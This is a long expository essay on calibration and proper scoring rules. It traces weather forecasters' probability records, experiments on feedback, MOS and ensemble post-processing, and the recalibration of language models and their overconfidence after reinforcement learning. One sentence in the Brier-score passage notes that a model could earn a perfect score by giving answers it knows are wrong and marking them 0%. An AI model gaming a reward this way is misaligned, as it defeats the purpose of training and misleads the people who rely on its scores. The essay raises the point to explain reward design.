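Calibration alone can't identify the best forecaster either. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) simulated four forecasters over 10,000 outcomes. One knew the current conditions and gave exactly the right distribution each time, another always gave the long-run distribution, and the other two gave distorted forecasts. A standard graphical check of calibration looked essentially perfect for all four. The paper recommends looking for the sharpest forecasts, meaning the most concentrated ones, among those that are calibrated. A proper scoring rule accounts for both calibration and sharpness in one number.

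Brier scores are hard to compare across different sets of cases. Yates imagines a diagnostician with a Brier score of 0.13 and a colleague with 0.23. If 10% of the first doctor's patients have the disease, always saying 10% would have scored 0.09, so that doctor did worse than the base rate. If 45% of the colleague's patients have it, always saying 45% would have scored 0.2475, so the colleague did slightly better than the base rate. Scores for language models tested on questions of different difficulty are hard to compare for the same reason. Unlike forecasters, models also have some control over the event they are predicting. A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving answers it knows to be wrong and marking them 0%, so training also has to reward correct answers.

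### Where properness falls short

Squared error strongly discourages large exaggerations but does little to discourage small misstatements, such as those from rounding. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 75% adds an expected 0.0025 to the penalty per forecast, while the penalty for an honest 70% forecast is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If 70% is right, it takes about 1,340 such forecasts for the expected advantage of saying 70% over 75% to reach two standard errors.

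The reward for finding out more can be just as small. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) considers an expert who must state the chance that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow and can flip it today at a fixed cost per flip. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, an eleventh flip improves the expected Brier score by about 0.001, and a hundred-and-first by less than 0.00002. The expert will stop flipping once the cost exceeds the gain. Proper rules all reward honesty, but they differ in how much they reward extra flips, and the paper derives the one that leads to the smallest expected error.

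Properness also assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score, which isn't the case in a contest. Suppose eleven forecasters all believe that the chance of rain is 70%, and a prize goes to whoever has the best Brier score for that day, with ties split equally. If all of them are honest, each gets one eleventh of the prize. But if only one says 80% instead, that forecaster has a 70% chance of winning the whole prize, because 80% scores best if it rains. Exaggeration is more likely to hurt a forecaster's chance of winning in a contest with many questions, but a forecaster who is behind near the end may still have nothing to lose by exaggerating.

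Money can distort forecasts in the opposite direction. A forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so risk-averse people whose pay depends on the score may shade their forecasts toward the middle. Experimental economists try to prevent this with the binarized scoring rule, under which a better score brings a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. In theory, even risk-averse people should then report what they believe. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) found that when they explained the incentives clearly, more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. The false reports leaned toward the middle, and people were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numbers describing the incentives. In a later version (2022), they also let people choose directly among the payoffs, and most didn't choose the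 one that should have been best for them.

People may state their beliefs honestly without elaborate payments. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared such payment schemes with simple questions that carried no reward for accuracy. The schemes with better theoretical properties didn't always produce better data. The Brier score's mathematics therefore shouldn't get all the credit for the weather record, since forecasters may have been honest for other reasons. This is less of a concern for language models, because reinforcement learning can favor well-rewarded statements without the model having to understand the scoring rule.

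A scoring rule cannot supply knowledge that the forecaster lacks. Under a proper rule, someone who believes 90% when the right figure is 70% expects the best score from saying 90%. In the 100-day example, the penalty of 0.022 is the same whether the forecaster was exaggerating or believed the 0% and 90%. A forecaster who was exaggerating can remove the penalty by being honest, but one who believed those figures first has to discover that they are wrong.

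## What feedback taught weather forecasters

The usual explanation for weather forecasters' calibration is that they quickly find out whether they were right. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide to decision making, cites weather forecasters and bridge players as proof that good calibration is possible, and tells readers they can build it through feedback and repetition. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, add racetrack bettors and note that all three groups get timely feedback.

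This explanation mixes two kinds of information. Outcome feedback is what happened in each case, such as rain on a day given a 70% chance. Calibration feedback compares a forecaster's stated probabilities with how often the events occurred over the whole record, and might show that it rained after only 47% of the 70% forecasts. Anyone can get outcome feedback by watching the weather, but calibration feedback requires someone to keep records and calculate these percentages.

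### The monthly printouts

Dickey (1967), in *Verification of Operational Probability of Precipitation Forecasts, April 1966-March 1967*, reviewed the first full year of public rain probabilities in the US Weather Bureau's Western Region. Early each morning, 43 stations gave probabilities for "Today", "Tonight" and "Tomorrow". A monthly computer printout then gave a station its Brier score and a table for comparing its stated probabilities with how often it had rained.

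A station could learn little about its skill from a raw Brier score, because wet places tend to have worse scores. In one of Dickey's examples, two stations both scored 0.11, but one had done better than the regional average for a place with its rainfall and the other had done worse. Dickey therefore also calculated each station's skill relative to the local base rate. Half the stations had a skill of at least 44% for "Today", 18% for "Tonight" and 8% for "Tomorrow". For "Tomorrow", a tenth of the stations did worse than the base rate.

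Dickey measured reliability with what researchers now call expected calibration error. Dickey warned that its low values came largely from the many forecasts of 10% or less and didn't represent the errors at higher probabilities.

The published scores covered whole stations, so one forecaster's excessive caution could cancel out a colleague's excessive boldness. Dickey strongly urged each forecaster to collect his own forecasts, compute his own Brier score and draw his own reliability graph. A forecaster who made one forecast a day for three periods would produce about 90 probabilities a month, and if he used 70% as rarely as the Philadelphia office had, only two of them would be 70%. Because chance has a large effect on small samples, he would need years of printouts to check his calibration at that probability.

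Dickey also wrote that studying the record can improve reliability but can't improve resolution, "no matter how long the record." A forecaster who finds that it rains on only half the days he gives a 70% chance can change the number to 50%, but this doesn't help him tell which of those days will be wet. Dickey thought that improving resolution required closer study of each weather situation, better forecasts of the large-scale air flow, and more knowledge of how that flow affects local rain.

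Lack of resolution contributed far more to the Brier score than miscalibration did. Stallard's counts for Philadelphia give a Brier score of about 0.089 for the period 12–24 hours ahead, of which miscalibration accounts for only about 0.0004. Perfect calibration would have made almost no difference to the score. In Tampere, where the forecasts greatly overstated the chance of precipitation, miscalibration accounts for 0.025 of a Brier score of 0.144. Correcting every probability with hindsight would have raised the skill of those forecasts from 19% to 34%. Calibration feedback therefore helps badly calibrated forecasters much more than well-calibrated ones.

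The Philadelphia forecasters achieved their record before the national program began, and Dickey reported considerable success in the West within the program's first 12 months. Years of feedback can't explain such early results, although the forecasters may have learned from seeing how earlier forecasts they had given in words turned out.

Forecasters also did not learn everything they needed from daily experience. In *Probability Forecasts*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) reported on the 1972 survey, taken seven years after the program had gone nationwide, in which many forecasters preferred an unofficial definition of the probability of precipitation. They concluded that forecasters needed training in probability and statistics. Impressions of how the public understood the forecasts also affected about half of the forecasters, leading some to move their probabilities toward 0% or 100% and others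 toward the base rate.

In these years, forecasters also received guidance forecasts before they made their decisions. In a test program in the West, the Weather Bureau found that local stations improved on their nearly independent forecasts after they received the guidance. A station's score could therefore have risen because of better guidance, more practice or the printouts.

### The Zierikzee experiment

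The Zierikzee experiment in the Netherlands tested the effect of feedback on working weather forecasters. *Impacts of Feedback and Experience on the Quality of Subjective Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Daan, 1984) compared forecasts from its first and second years. *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (Önkal and Muradoğlu, 1995) cites it as one of two field studies in which calibration feedback worked for weather forecasters.

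By the second year, however, the forecasters had also had a year of practice at stating probabilities. Either the practice or the feedback could have improved their forecasts, and comparing two successive years can't separate the two effects. That would take a second group of forecasters who practiced for the same year without feedback. This group would also help control for differences in the weather between years. If the second year was easier to forecast, scores would improve even if nobody had learned anything.

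Önkal and Muradoğlu's own experiment shows how large that last effect can be. For four weeks, 68 business students in Ankara forecast the weekly price changes of 34 Turkish stocks by giving a probability to each of six ranges, from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three feedback groups. The first saw only the new prices. The second also saw each actual price change next to the probabilities they had given. The third got all of this plus an overall accuracy score and detailed calibration feedback. The table shows each group's median calibration score, where lower is better, and the score for always giving the six ranges equal probabilities.

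| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.061 | 0.369 | 0.106 | 0.035 |
| Price changes next to own forecasts | 0.088 | 0.373 | 0.076 | 0.030 |
| Calibration feedback and overall score | 0.078 | 0.365 | 0.089 | 0.029 |
| Equal probabilities every time | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.108 | 0.057 |

All three groups were much worse calibrated in the second week, just after their first feedback, but better calibrated in the fourth week than in the first. The score for always stating equal probabilities, which involves no learning, also improved, from 0.079 to 0.057. That gain of 0.022 is nearly as large as the 0.026 gain in the group that saw only prices, so most of that group's apparent learning between the first and last weeks may have been a change in the market.

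The other two groups improved by about twice as much or more, but all three ended with almost the same calibration. The fullest feedback had a clearer advantage in overall accuracy, measured by a version of the Brier score for six ranges. The group that received it improved from 0.887 to 0.818 and was the only one to beat 0.833, the score for giving all six ranges equal probability. The other two finished at 0.882 and 0.891.

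### Feedback in the laboratory

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people far more practice than most experiments do. Stone and Opel (2000) describe the procedure in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*. Participants completed 11 sessions of 200 general knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. After every session, they received their own calibration graph and scores, and discussed them with a researcher for five to ten minutes.

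The participants' calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. This timing suggests that the feedback was the main cause, since one would expect practice to bring further gains over the remaining sessions. It also suggests that participants learned something simple enough to pick up from one look at a graph, such as to say 75% whenever they felt like saying 90%.

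A simple correction may not suit other tasks, since the training helped modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before any training, so good calibration in a forecaster doesn't prove that feedback produced it.

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared several kinds of feedback. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, predicting the winners of college football games and stating how sure they were. Before each of the last three sessions, one group learned only the results, and other groups also received either calibration feedback or one of two other summaries of their performance.

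Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced the tendency to state probabilities that were too high, with the change coming in a single step between the second and third sessions. People who learned only the results changed very little. They had practiced just as much, so practice can't explain the difference between the groups. Zierikzee had no such comparison group. Feedback about resolution did no better than the results alone, as Dickey would have expected. A forecaster who learns that he fails to separate likely winners from likely losers still doesn't know which teams to favor.

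Stone and Opel tested Dickey's distinction more fully, using questions about art history. Some participants received feedback on their performance, which reduced their overconfidence but didn't improve their resolution, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Others received lessons in art history, which improved their resolution but increased their overconfidence, since they overestimated how much better they had become. A weather service that gives its forecasters new knowledge may therefore also need to show them their calibration again.

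Outcome feedback can still help. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, asked people to forecast inflation in unnamed countries from real historical data. Those who learned the actual figure after each forecast became less overconfident than those who never did, and they stayed that way after the feedback stopped. They also overestimated inflation by less. But their forecasts became more erratic, which offset this improvement, so their overall accuracy was no better.

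In the earlier experiments Niu and Harvey reviewed, outcome feedback tended to help when the questions were related but not when they covered miscellaneous general knowledge, which helps explain why it had failed so often. In a 1993 experiment by Winman and Juslin, people judged which of two causes of death was more common among Swedes. Their overconfidence disappeared when they learned whether each answer was right and persisted when they didn't. Subbotin (1996) found that outcome feedback reduced underconfidence on easy questions about the sizes of European cities or countries but didn't reduce overconfidence on hard ones. When he repeated the experiment with unrelated questions, the feedback had no effect.

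These results make it more plausible that forecasters learned from outcomes alone, because rain forecasts are closely related to one another. A forecaster who has seen a hundred cold fronts cross the same city can remember roughly how many brought rain. By contrast, someone who learns that their guess about the length of the Nile was wrong learns little about how much to trust their guess about Mozart.

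Calibration feedback sometimes fails too. Sieck and Arkes asked participants to judge from five facts whether a prospective juror favored physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did. They were highly overconfident and performed worse than the equation. Neither outcome feedback nor calibration feedback reduced overconfidence in the first two experiments, but an enhanced form of calibration feedback reduced it in the third. Participants then relied more on the equation, and their judgments improved. Calibration feedback can therefore improve accuracy indirectly, by persuading people that they need help.

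Feedback can also push confidence in the wrong direction. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course that included repeated tests with feedback. Before the course, the analysts' ranges for the populations of cities were too narrow, and afterward their ranges were better calibrated. On true-or-false questions about the same subject, they had been underconfident and became more so. Improvement on one task was unrelated to improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made the analysts less confident in general, without making them better at judging when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone would not obviously produce this pattern.

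### Bridge players and physicians

Bridge players are the other standard example of good calibration. In bridge, one side commits to winning a certain number of tricks, called its contract, and within minutes everyone at the table knows whether it succeeded. Kelly and Mandel cite a 1987 study by Keren as evidence that experienced players have excellent calibration.

Physicians diagnosing pneumonia are the standard contrast. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, a reprint of work from 1981, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009) studied physicians at an outpatient clinic who estimated the probability that a patient had pneumonia. The physicians overestimated it, but they responded sensibly to differences in how informative each symptom was and seemed to use base rates correctly. Like the Tampere forecasters, they had useful information but gave probabilities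 that were too high.

The physicians got poorer feedback than weather forecasters do. Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* reports that physicians were more likely to order a chest X-ray the more likely they thought pneumonia was. Patients they sent home without an X-ray might also have had pneumonia, and the physicians could easily never have found out.

Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients with coughs and X-rays the 100 who seem most likely to have pneumonia. The X-rays show pneumonia in 30 of them, and 9 of the other 900 have it but go undetected. The base rate is 3.9%, but 30% of the patients whose results the doctor sees have the disease. A doctor who judged new patients by those results would greatly overestimate their chance of having pneumonia.

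This explanation for the physicians' overestimates has two weaknesses. The physicians appeared to use base rates correctly, even though selective X-rays should have distorted their use of them. And the X-rays they ordered should have given them the feedback needed to correct their overestimates, by showing that many of the patients they suspected of having pneumonia were healthy. Physicians also have a reason to overestimate, because missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

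According to Kelly and Mandel, intelligence analysts get little or no timely feedback on their performance. Yet an earlier analysis of more than 2,000 analysts' forecasts found underconfidence, especially when the analysts were likely to face heavy pressure to account for their judgments. Poor feedback therefore doesn't always lead to overconfidence, and the direction of the error may depend more on which mistakes people in a profession are punished for.

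### Which conditions matter

The comparison between professions suggests five conditions that make it easier to become calibrated. Rain forecasting meets all of them.

| Condition | Rain forecasts | Bridge contracts | Pneumonia judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A precisely defined event | At least 0.01 inch in the gauge | The side wins enough tricks or doesn't | Fairly clear with an X-ray, less so without |
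| Many similar cases | Several forecasts a day | Many hands in an evening | Many patients with similar symptoms |
| Prompt outcomes | Within a day or two | Within minutes | Soon, if the doctor orders an X-ray |
| Outcomes that the forecast doesn't alter | Yes | Yes, though the player's skill affects them | No, because treatment may cure a patient before anyone confirms the disease |
| Every case scored | Yes | Yes | No, mainly the patients who seem ill |

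Similarity has the most experimental support of the five. Outcome feedback reduced miscalibration on some sets of related questions but usually didn't on unrelated ones. These were small laboratory tasks, though, and similarity wasn't enough on Subbotin's hard questions.

There is little evidence here that feedback within hours works better than feedback within weeks, though speed is part of the usual explanation. None of these experiments compared prompt feedback with delayed feedback. In the football experiment, participants waited until the next weekly session for their calibration feedback, and it still worked. Dickey's printouts came monthly. Prompt outcomes do have a practical advantage, since they let a forecaster build up a record sooner.

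It may not be necessary to score every case either. In a second experiment, Niu and Harvey varied how often people learned the outcome, for example after every forecast or after every other one, and more frequent feedback had no greater effect. Skipping every other case is harmless because the remaining cases are still typical. But a doctor who X-rays only the patients who seem ill can't learn how many of the others were ill too. Scoring only some cases is probably enough as long as the forecast doesn't determine which ones, although no experiment here tested this.

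The weather record offers only circumstantial evidence that a precise definition of the event matters. The St. Louis forecasters did well on rain at a single gauge, which they forecast every day, but not on rain anywhere in the area. Checking forecasts against a gauge may have kept them tied to the official definition, even though many forecasters preferred a different one.

The case for judging forecasts by outcomes they don't alter rests more on logic than on experiments. A forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, so the observed frequency of rain is a fair test of the stated probability. But if a doctor says there is an 80% chance of pneumonia, prescribes antibiotics and sees the patient recover, the recovery fits both a correct diagnosis and a mistaken one. The doctor could repeat this with hundreds of patients and still not know whether 80% was too high.

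## Statistical correction of forecasts after the fact

When forecasters in Tampere gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained only 47% of the time. The forecasters could have studied that record and lowered their numbers, or someone else could have replaced every 70% with 47% before the forecast went out. The second method also works for a computer model, which doesn't adjust its forecasts in response to its own reliability diagram.

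A correction has to be based on the record of the forecaster being corrected. If an editor in Philadelphia had used Tampere's figures to change the local forecaster's 70% to 47%, the published forecasts would have been too low, because it rained on 69% of those occasions.

### Model output statistics

A numerical weather model uses the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its current state. The main US model of the late 1960s gave results only at 12-hour steps, and its lowest layer was about 500 meters deep. Its output didn't include the chance of rain at a particular airport. Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry of the Weather Service developed a way to estimate that chance, called model output statistics (MOS), and published it in a 1972 paper. Dallavalle's *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service* describes the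 method.

The developers first match an archive of the model's past forecasts with the weather that followed, writing 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. They then fit an equation of the form

Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₖXₖ

where Y is the chance of rain and each X is a predictor, usually taken from the model's output. In the first rain equations, every predictor was 1 if some quantity exceeded a cutoff and 0 otherwise. A program picks the predictor that best accounts for past rain, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. When the numerical model makes a new forecast, the developers put its output into the same equation.

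Suppose the equation starts at a 5% chance of rain, adds 20 points if the model predicts humidity above 70%, and adds another 35 if it predicts humidity above 90%. A predicted humidity of 95% then gives a 60% chance of rain. If the model tends to predict too much humidity, the equation already corrects for that, because the developers fitted it to how often it rained after such predictions, not to how often it rains when the air really is that humid.

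The fitting procedure minimizes the mean squared difference between the forecast probability Y and the outcome, which is the Brier score. MOS therefore applies a proper scoring rule to an equation rather than to a human forecaster. Over the archive, the average forecast also equals the observed frequency of rain. However, the equation's terms can add up to a probability below 0% or above 100%.

MOS combines several predictors, so it can separate wet days from dry ones better than any single output of the numerical model. It can therefore improve resolution as well as calibration.

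Statistical correction is weak because it relies on past forecasts. Glahn warned in 1968 that the numerical model should change little between the years in the archive and the day of use. When he and Lowry tested their probabilities of frozen precipitation on new data, they found a bias and suspected that a change to the numerical model had caused it. Even an improvement to the model can cause a bias. If a new version no longer makes the air too humid, the old equation will still correct for the excess humidity and give too low a chance of rain.

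One remedy is to keep updating the correction. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, describe how a national forecasting center corrected model temperatures by subtracting a running average of past errors:

new average = 0.98 × old average + 0.02 × latest error

With these weights, an error loses half its influence after about 34 updates. A larger weight on the latest error would make the correction adapt faster to a new model but also follow chance fluctuations more.

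### What human forecasters did with the guidance

In January 1972, MOS replaced the rain probabilities that forecasters at the national center had been preparing by hand for local offices. The following winter, Murphy and Winkler tested its influence on nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle. On each shift, the forecasters stated a probability of rain after looking at everything except the MOS forecast, then looked at that forecast and stated a final probability.

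When a MOS forecast differed from their own, forecasters moved on average only about a fifth of the way toward it. At that rate, a forecaster at 50% who saw a MOS forecast of 30% would end up at 46%. The forecasters' scores barely changed, improving slightly in Great Falls, where MOS had scored slightly better than they had, and worsening slightly in Seattle, where it had scored slightly worse.

The forecasters also didn't adopt the guidance's average level. In Seattle, MOS forecasts averaged 43% and the forecasters' first probabilities averaged 34.9%. If they had moved a fifth of the way toward MOS every time, their average would have risen by about 1.6 points, but it rose by only 0.2.

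The experiment probably understates how useful MOS was. The forecasters saw it last, after they had taken in most of the information it offered. Mountains strongly affect rain at these stations, and the early equations didn't handle such local effects well.

The table shows Carter and Polger's national skill scores for the first full cold season with MOS rain guidance and for the last season they covered. The forecasts were based on the midnight GMT model run.

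| Hours ahead | Local forecasters, 1972–73 | MOS, 1972–73 | Local forecasters, 1985–86 | MOS, 1985–86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–24 | 43.1% | 34.8% | 46.9% | 41.7% |
| 24–36 | 31.3% | 29.3% | 38.2% | 35.3% |
| 36–48 | 20.8% | 16.8% | 30.6% | 27.7% |

The forecasters stayed ahead at every range, but for the nearest period their lead shrank from 8.3 points to 5.2. The guidance improved suddenly between the winters of 1975–76 and 1976–77. For 12–24 hours ahead, the skill of MOS rose by 8.8 points and that of the forecasters by only 3.2. For 36–48 hours ahead, MOS gained 4.5 points and the forecasters 3.8. Forecasters probably relied more on the guidance at the longer range, where fresh observations were less useful. But they also saw the numerical model's own charts, so improvements in the model could have raised both scores, and the second winter may also have been easier to forecast.

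Very little of the human forecasters' calibration seems to have come from guidance. Stallard's forecasters in Philadelphia were already well calibrated in 1963–65, years before MOS existed. Computers contributed much more to the later rise in skill, either through MOS or through the numerical models behind it. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that samples of human and model-based rain probabilities from this later period were relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in resolution.

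Separate reliability diagrams for two kinds of forecast can't show whether one contains information that the other lacks. *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program* (Sangster and Manker, 1986) addresses this by sorting forecasts by the MOS probability and Sangster's probability together. Sangster forecast rain for the coming night at 30 stations in the central United States on 62 days, using six possible values. The table shows the results when MOS gave 10% or 30%.

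| Sangster's forecast | Cases with MOS at 10% | Rain | Cases with MOS at 30% | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 | 21% | 0 | – |
| 10% | 388 | 7% | 35 | 14% |
| 30% | 140 | 21% | 197 | 37% |
| 50% | 8 | 38% | 38 | 53% |
| 70% | 0 | – | 3 | 67% |
| All | 565 | 12% | 273 | 36% |

When MOS gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained 14% of the time if Sangster said 10% and 53% of the time if he said 50%. He was separating cases to which MOS gave the same probability, and his Brier score for the 30% cases was about 5% better than that of MOS. When MOS gave a 10% chance, he did no better than MOS overall, because it rained after six of the 29 forecasts he lowered to zero.

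The MOS forecasts also contained information that Sangster's lacked. When he forecast a 30% chance of rain, it rained 21% of the time if the MOS forecast was 10% and 37% of the time if it was 30%. A formula combining the two forecasts could therefore have been more accurate than either alone. But Sangster was only one forecaster, and he worked from a newer numerical model than the one behind MOS, so the information he added may have come from that model rather than his judgment.

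Judgment can still matter when a forecaster sees something the numerical model missed. The Weather Service came to give special attention to cases where a local office departed from MOS by at least 20 points. Leftwich, in *Using Skill Scores to Assist Assessment of the "Man-MOS-Met Mix"*, describes one from February 2000, when an office in Missouri gave a 70% chance of precipitation that night against 20% from MOS. The forecaster had noticed that a band of snow was running a few hours later than the numerical model had predicted. Across such departures in the central states that winter, MOS did better than the local forecasters when it used the midnight model run but worse when it used the noon run.

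Human forecasters have since found statistical guidance harder to beat. Novak and colleagues found that forecasters beat the uncorrected output of two US models by 20% to 40%, and that of a leading European model by 5% to 15%, when predicting rainfall of at least an inch on the first day. But in 2012 they did no better than a corrected combination of many model runs, which was available an hour before their forecast.

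### Correcting ensembles

Forecasters run a numerical model many times from slightly different starting conditions, sometimes along with other models. This set of runs is called an ensemble. The share of runs with rain gives a first estimate of the probability of rain, and the spread of the runs shows how uncertain the forecast is.

Raw ensembles are usually overconfident because their runs share many of the same simplifications, and the differences in starting conditions don't cover everything that is unknown about the atmosphere. If the real temperature behaved like one more run added to an ensemble of 50, it would be equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It would then fall outside the range of the 50 runs 2 times in 51, or about 4% of the time. With raw ensembles, it typically falls outside that range much more often.

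The remedy extends MOS. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues proposed in 2005 that the forecast be a bell curve whose mean and variance both come from fitted equations:

mean = a + b × (ensemble mean)

variance = c + d × (ensemble variance)

If the runs have a standard deviation of 1°C but the real error has a standard deviation of 2°C, an interval meant to contain the temperature 90% of the time will contain it only 59% of the time. Using the fitted variance doubles the interval's width. Because that variance still depends on the spread of the runs, days when the runs disagree more can still get wider intervals.

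To fit the equations, they used the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities such as temperature. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be x or lower, and let y be the temperature that occurs. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the temperature turned out to be x or lower and 0 otherwise. At each x, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will it be x or lower?", and the integral adds these up over all values of x. Lower is better. The same score can be written as

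CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. If three runs give 18, 20 and 22°C and the temperature is 21°C, the average error is 1.67. Half the average difference between draws is 0.89, so the CRPS is 0.78.

The CRPS is strictly proper for any forecast with a finite mean. If the temperature varies around a known mean with a standard deviation of 2°C, a forecaster should expect these scores:

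| Stated standard deviation | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|
| 0°C (a single number) | 1.60 |
| 1°C | 1.22 |
| 2°C | 1.13 |
| 4°C | 1.31 |

Developers now train neural networks on past weather to minimize the CRPS directly. The network makes several forecasts from the same starting conditions, using different random inputs. The first term of the score penalizes forecasts for being far from what happened, and the second rewards them for differing from one another. On average, the score is best when the spread of the forecasts matches the real uncertainty.

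The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a network trained this way into daily operation in July 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models. But part of such an advantage can come from comparing a trained network with an uncorrected physics-based model. In a 2024 paper on this approach, the center's researchers found that the network beat their physics-based ensemble on forecasts several weeks ahead before correction, but that the two were about equal after they removed the influence of each model's biases.

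A good score at each place doesn't guarantee consistency between places, as the St. Louis forecasters showed when they gave probabilities for single gauges and for the whole area. Alet, Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained a network called FGN only on the CRPS at individual locations, but found that its forecasts still captured how the weather at different places varies together.

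### Recalibrating a language model

Developers can similarly change a language model itself by rewarding it for stating confidence that scores well, but correcting its stated confidence afterward takes fewer resources. They ask the model questions with known answers, record how often it is right at each level of confidence, and replace the stated number with the observed frequency. The following table shows invented figures for 1,000 questions and for the model's accuracy on a harder and an easier set.

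| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right (the corrected confidence) | Share right, harder set | Share right, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 45% | 25% | 65% |
| 80% | 300 | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 95% | 500 | 80% | 55% | 95% |

On the original questions, the model's mean confidence is 83.5% but only 67% of its answers are right. The correction reduces the expected calibration error from 0.165 to zero and the Brier score from 0.229 to 0.202. These figures overstate the correction's benefit, because they come from the same questions used to fit it.

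A table like this can be badly wrong when it is based on few questions. The model that tried to solve open conjectures gave only one of them 90%, and failed to solve it. A table based on that record would turn every later 90% into 0%. Developers therefore often fit a smooth curve instead. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues studied one such method, temperature scaling, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Its curve has a single adjustable number. When applied to a stated probability p, the method divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by that number. Dividing by 2 turns 95% into 81%, 80% into 67% and 60% into 55%. Shrinking the log-odds moves a probability toward 50% but never past it, so the method can't turn 60% into the 45% in the table. Adding a constant to the log-odds removes this limit.

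Such a curve cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones that have the same stated confidence. In the example, 180 of the answers marked 80% are right and 120 are wrong, and all 300 become 60%. As long as higher stated confidence still maps to higher corrected confidence, the ranking of answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC. MOS can improve on this because it uses other predictors. A correction for a language model could also use other predictors, such as the agreement among repeated answers.

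Statistical correction helps least when a model gives most of its answers nearly the same confidence, as the small Qwen2.5 models did in the 2026 test by Ghosh and colleagues. Correction can then do little more than replace that confidence with the model's average accuracy. This helps explain why the Qwen2.5 models' corrected confidence was well calibrated but stayed close to the base rate.

The correction also fails when the questions change. On the harder set, if the model uses each confidence level as often as before, its corrected confidence averages 67%, but only 44.5% of its answers are right. The correction still helps there, since the gap would have been 39 points without it. On the easier set, the correction makes a nearly perfectly calibrated model badly underconfident, raising its calibration error from 0.025 to 0.19.

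*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) reports this kind of failure in image classifiers. Temperature scaling worked well on images like those used to fit it, but calibration got worse as the researchers distorted the images more.

A new version of a language model can also make the old correction curve wrong, just as a new numerical model can invalidate a MOS equation. A weather service can update its correction every day because new observations keep arriving. To do the same, a language model's developer would need a steady supply of correct answers to the kinds of questions people are now asking.

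## How ordinary training makes language models overconfident

The first stage of a language model's training, pretraining, resembles weather forecasting. At every point in its training text, the model gives a probability to each token that could come next. Its penalty depends on the probability it gave the actual next token, under the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. If the next word after passages of a certain kind is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving exactly those probabilities.

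Pretraining also meets the conditions that help rain forecasters become calibrated. The model predicts a precisely defined event, the next token, and gets the outcome immediately. Training scores every token, and a prediction can't change text that is already written. A large model gets trillions of outcomes during pretraining, while a forecaster gets a few a day.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a short argument for why this leads to calibration. Suppose the texts to which a model gives more than some cutoff probability have a total probability of 50% under the model, but make up only 40% of real text. We can multiply the probability of each of these texts by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to one. At s = 1, the slope of the average penalty is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10,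 so lowering s slightly reduces the penalty. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, training that continues until no such improvement remains will close the gap. The argument covers only a single cutoff, so it doesn't guarantee an expected calibration error of zero.

### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Early measurements agreed with the theory. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large pretrained models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained version of that model was also well calibrated, but that later training made its calibration much worse. Kadavath and colleagues had also seen poor calibration after reinforcement learning, but temperature scaling corrected most of the error. The probabilities had become too extreme but still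 carried information about which answers were right.

A correctness-only reward can produce exactly this distortion. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell from a question, option A has a 70% chance of being right and option B has a 30% chance. If the model writes A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward rises in a straight line with q and is highest at q = 1. A model that writes A 70% of the time gets 0.58 on average, and one that always writes A gets 0.70. With two options, the expected reward is one minus the expected absolute error, so this reward has the same flaw as scoring a forecaster by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of the model's best guess toward 100%, even if that guess is right only 70% of the time.

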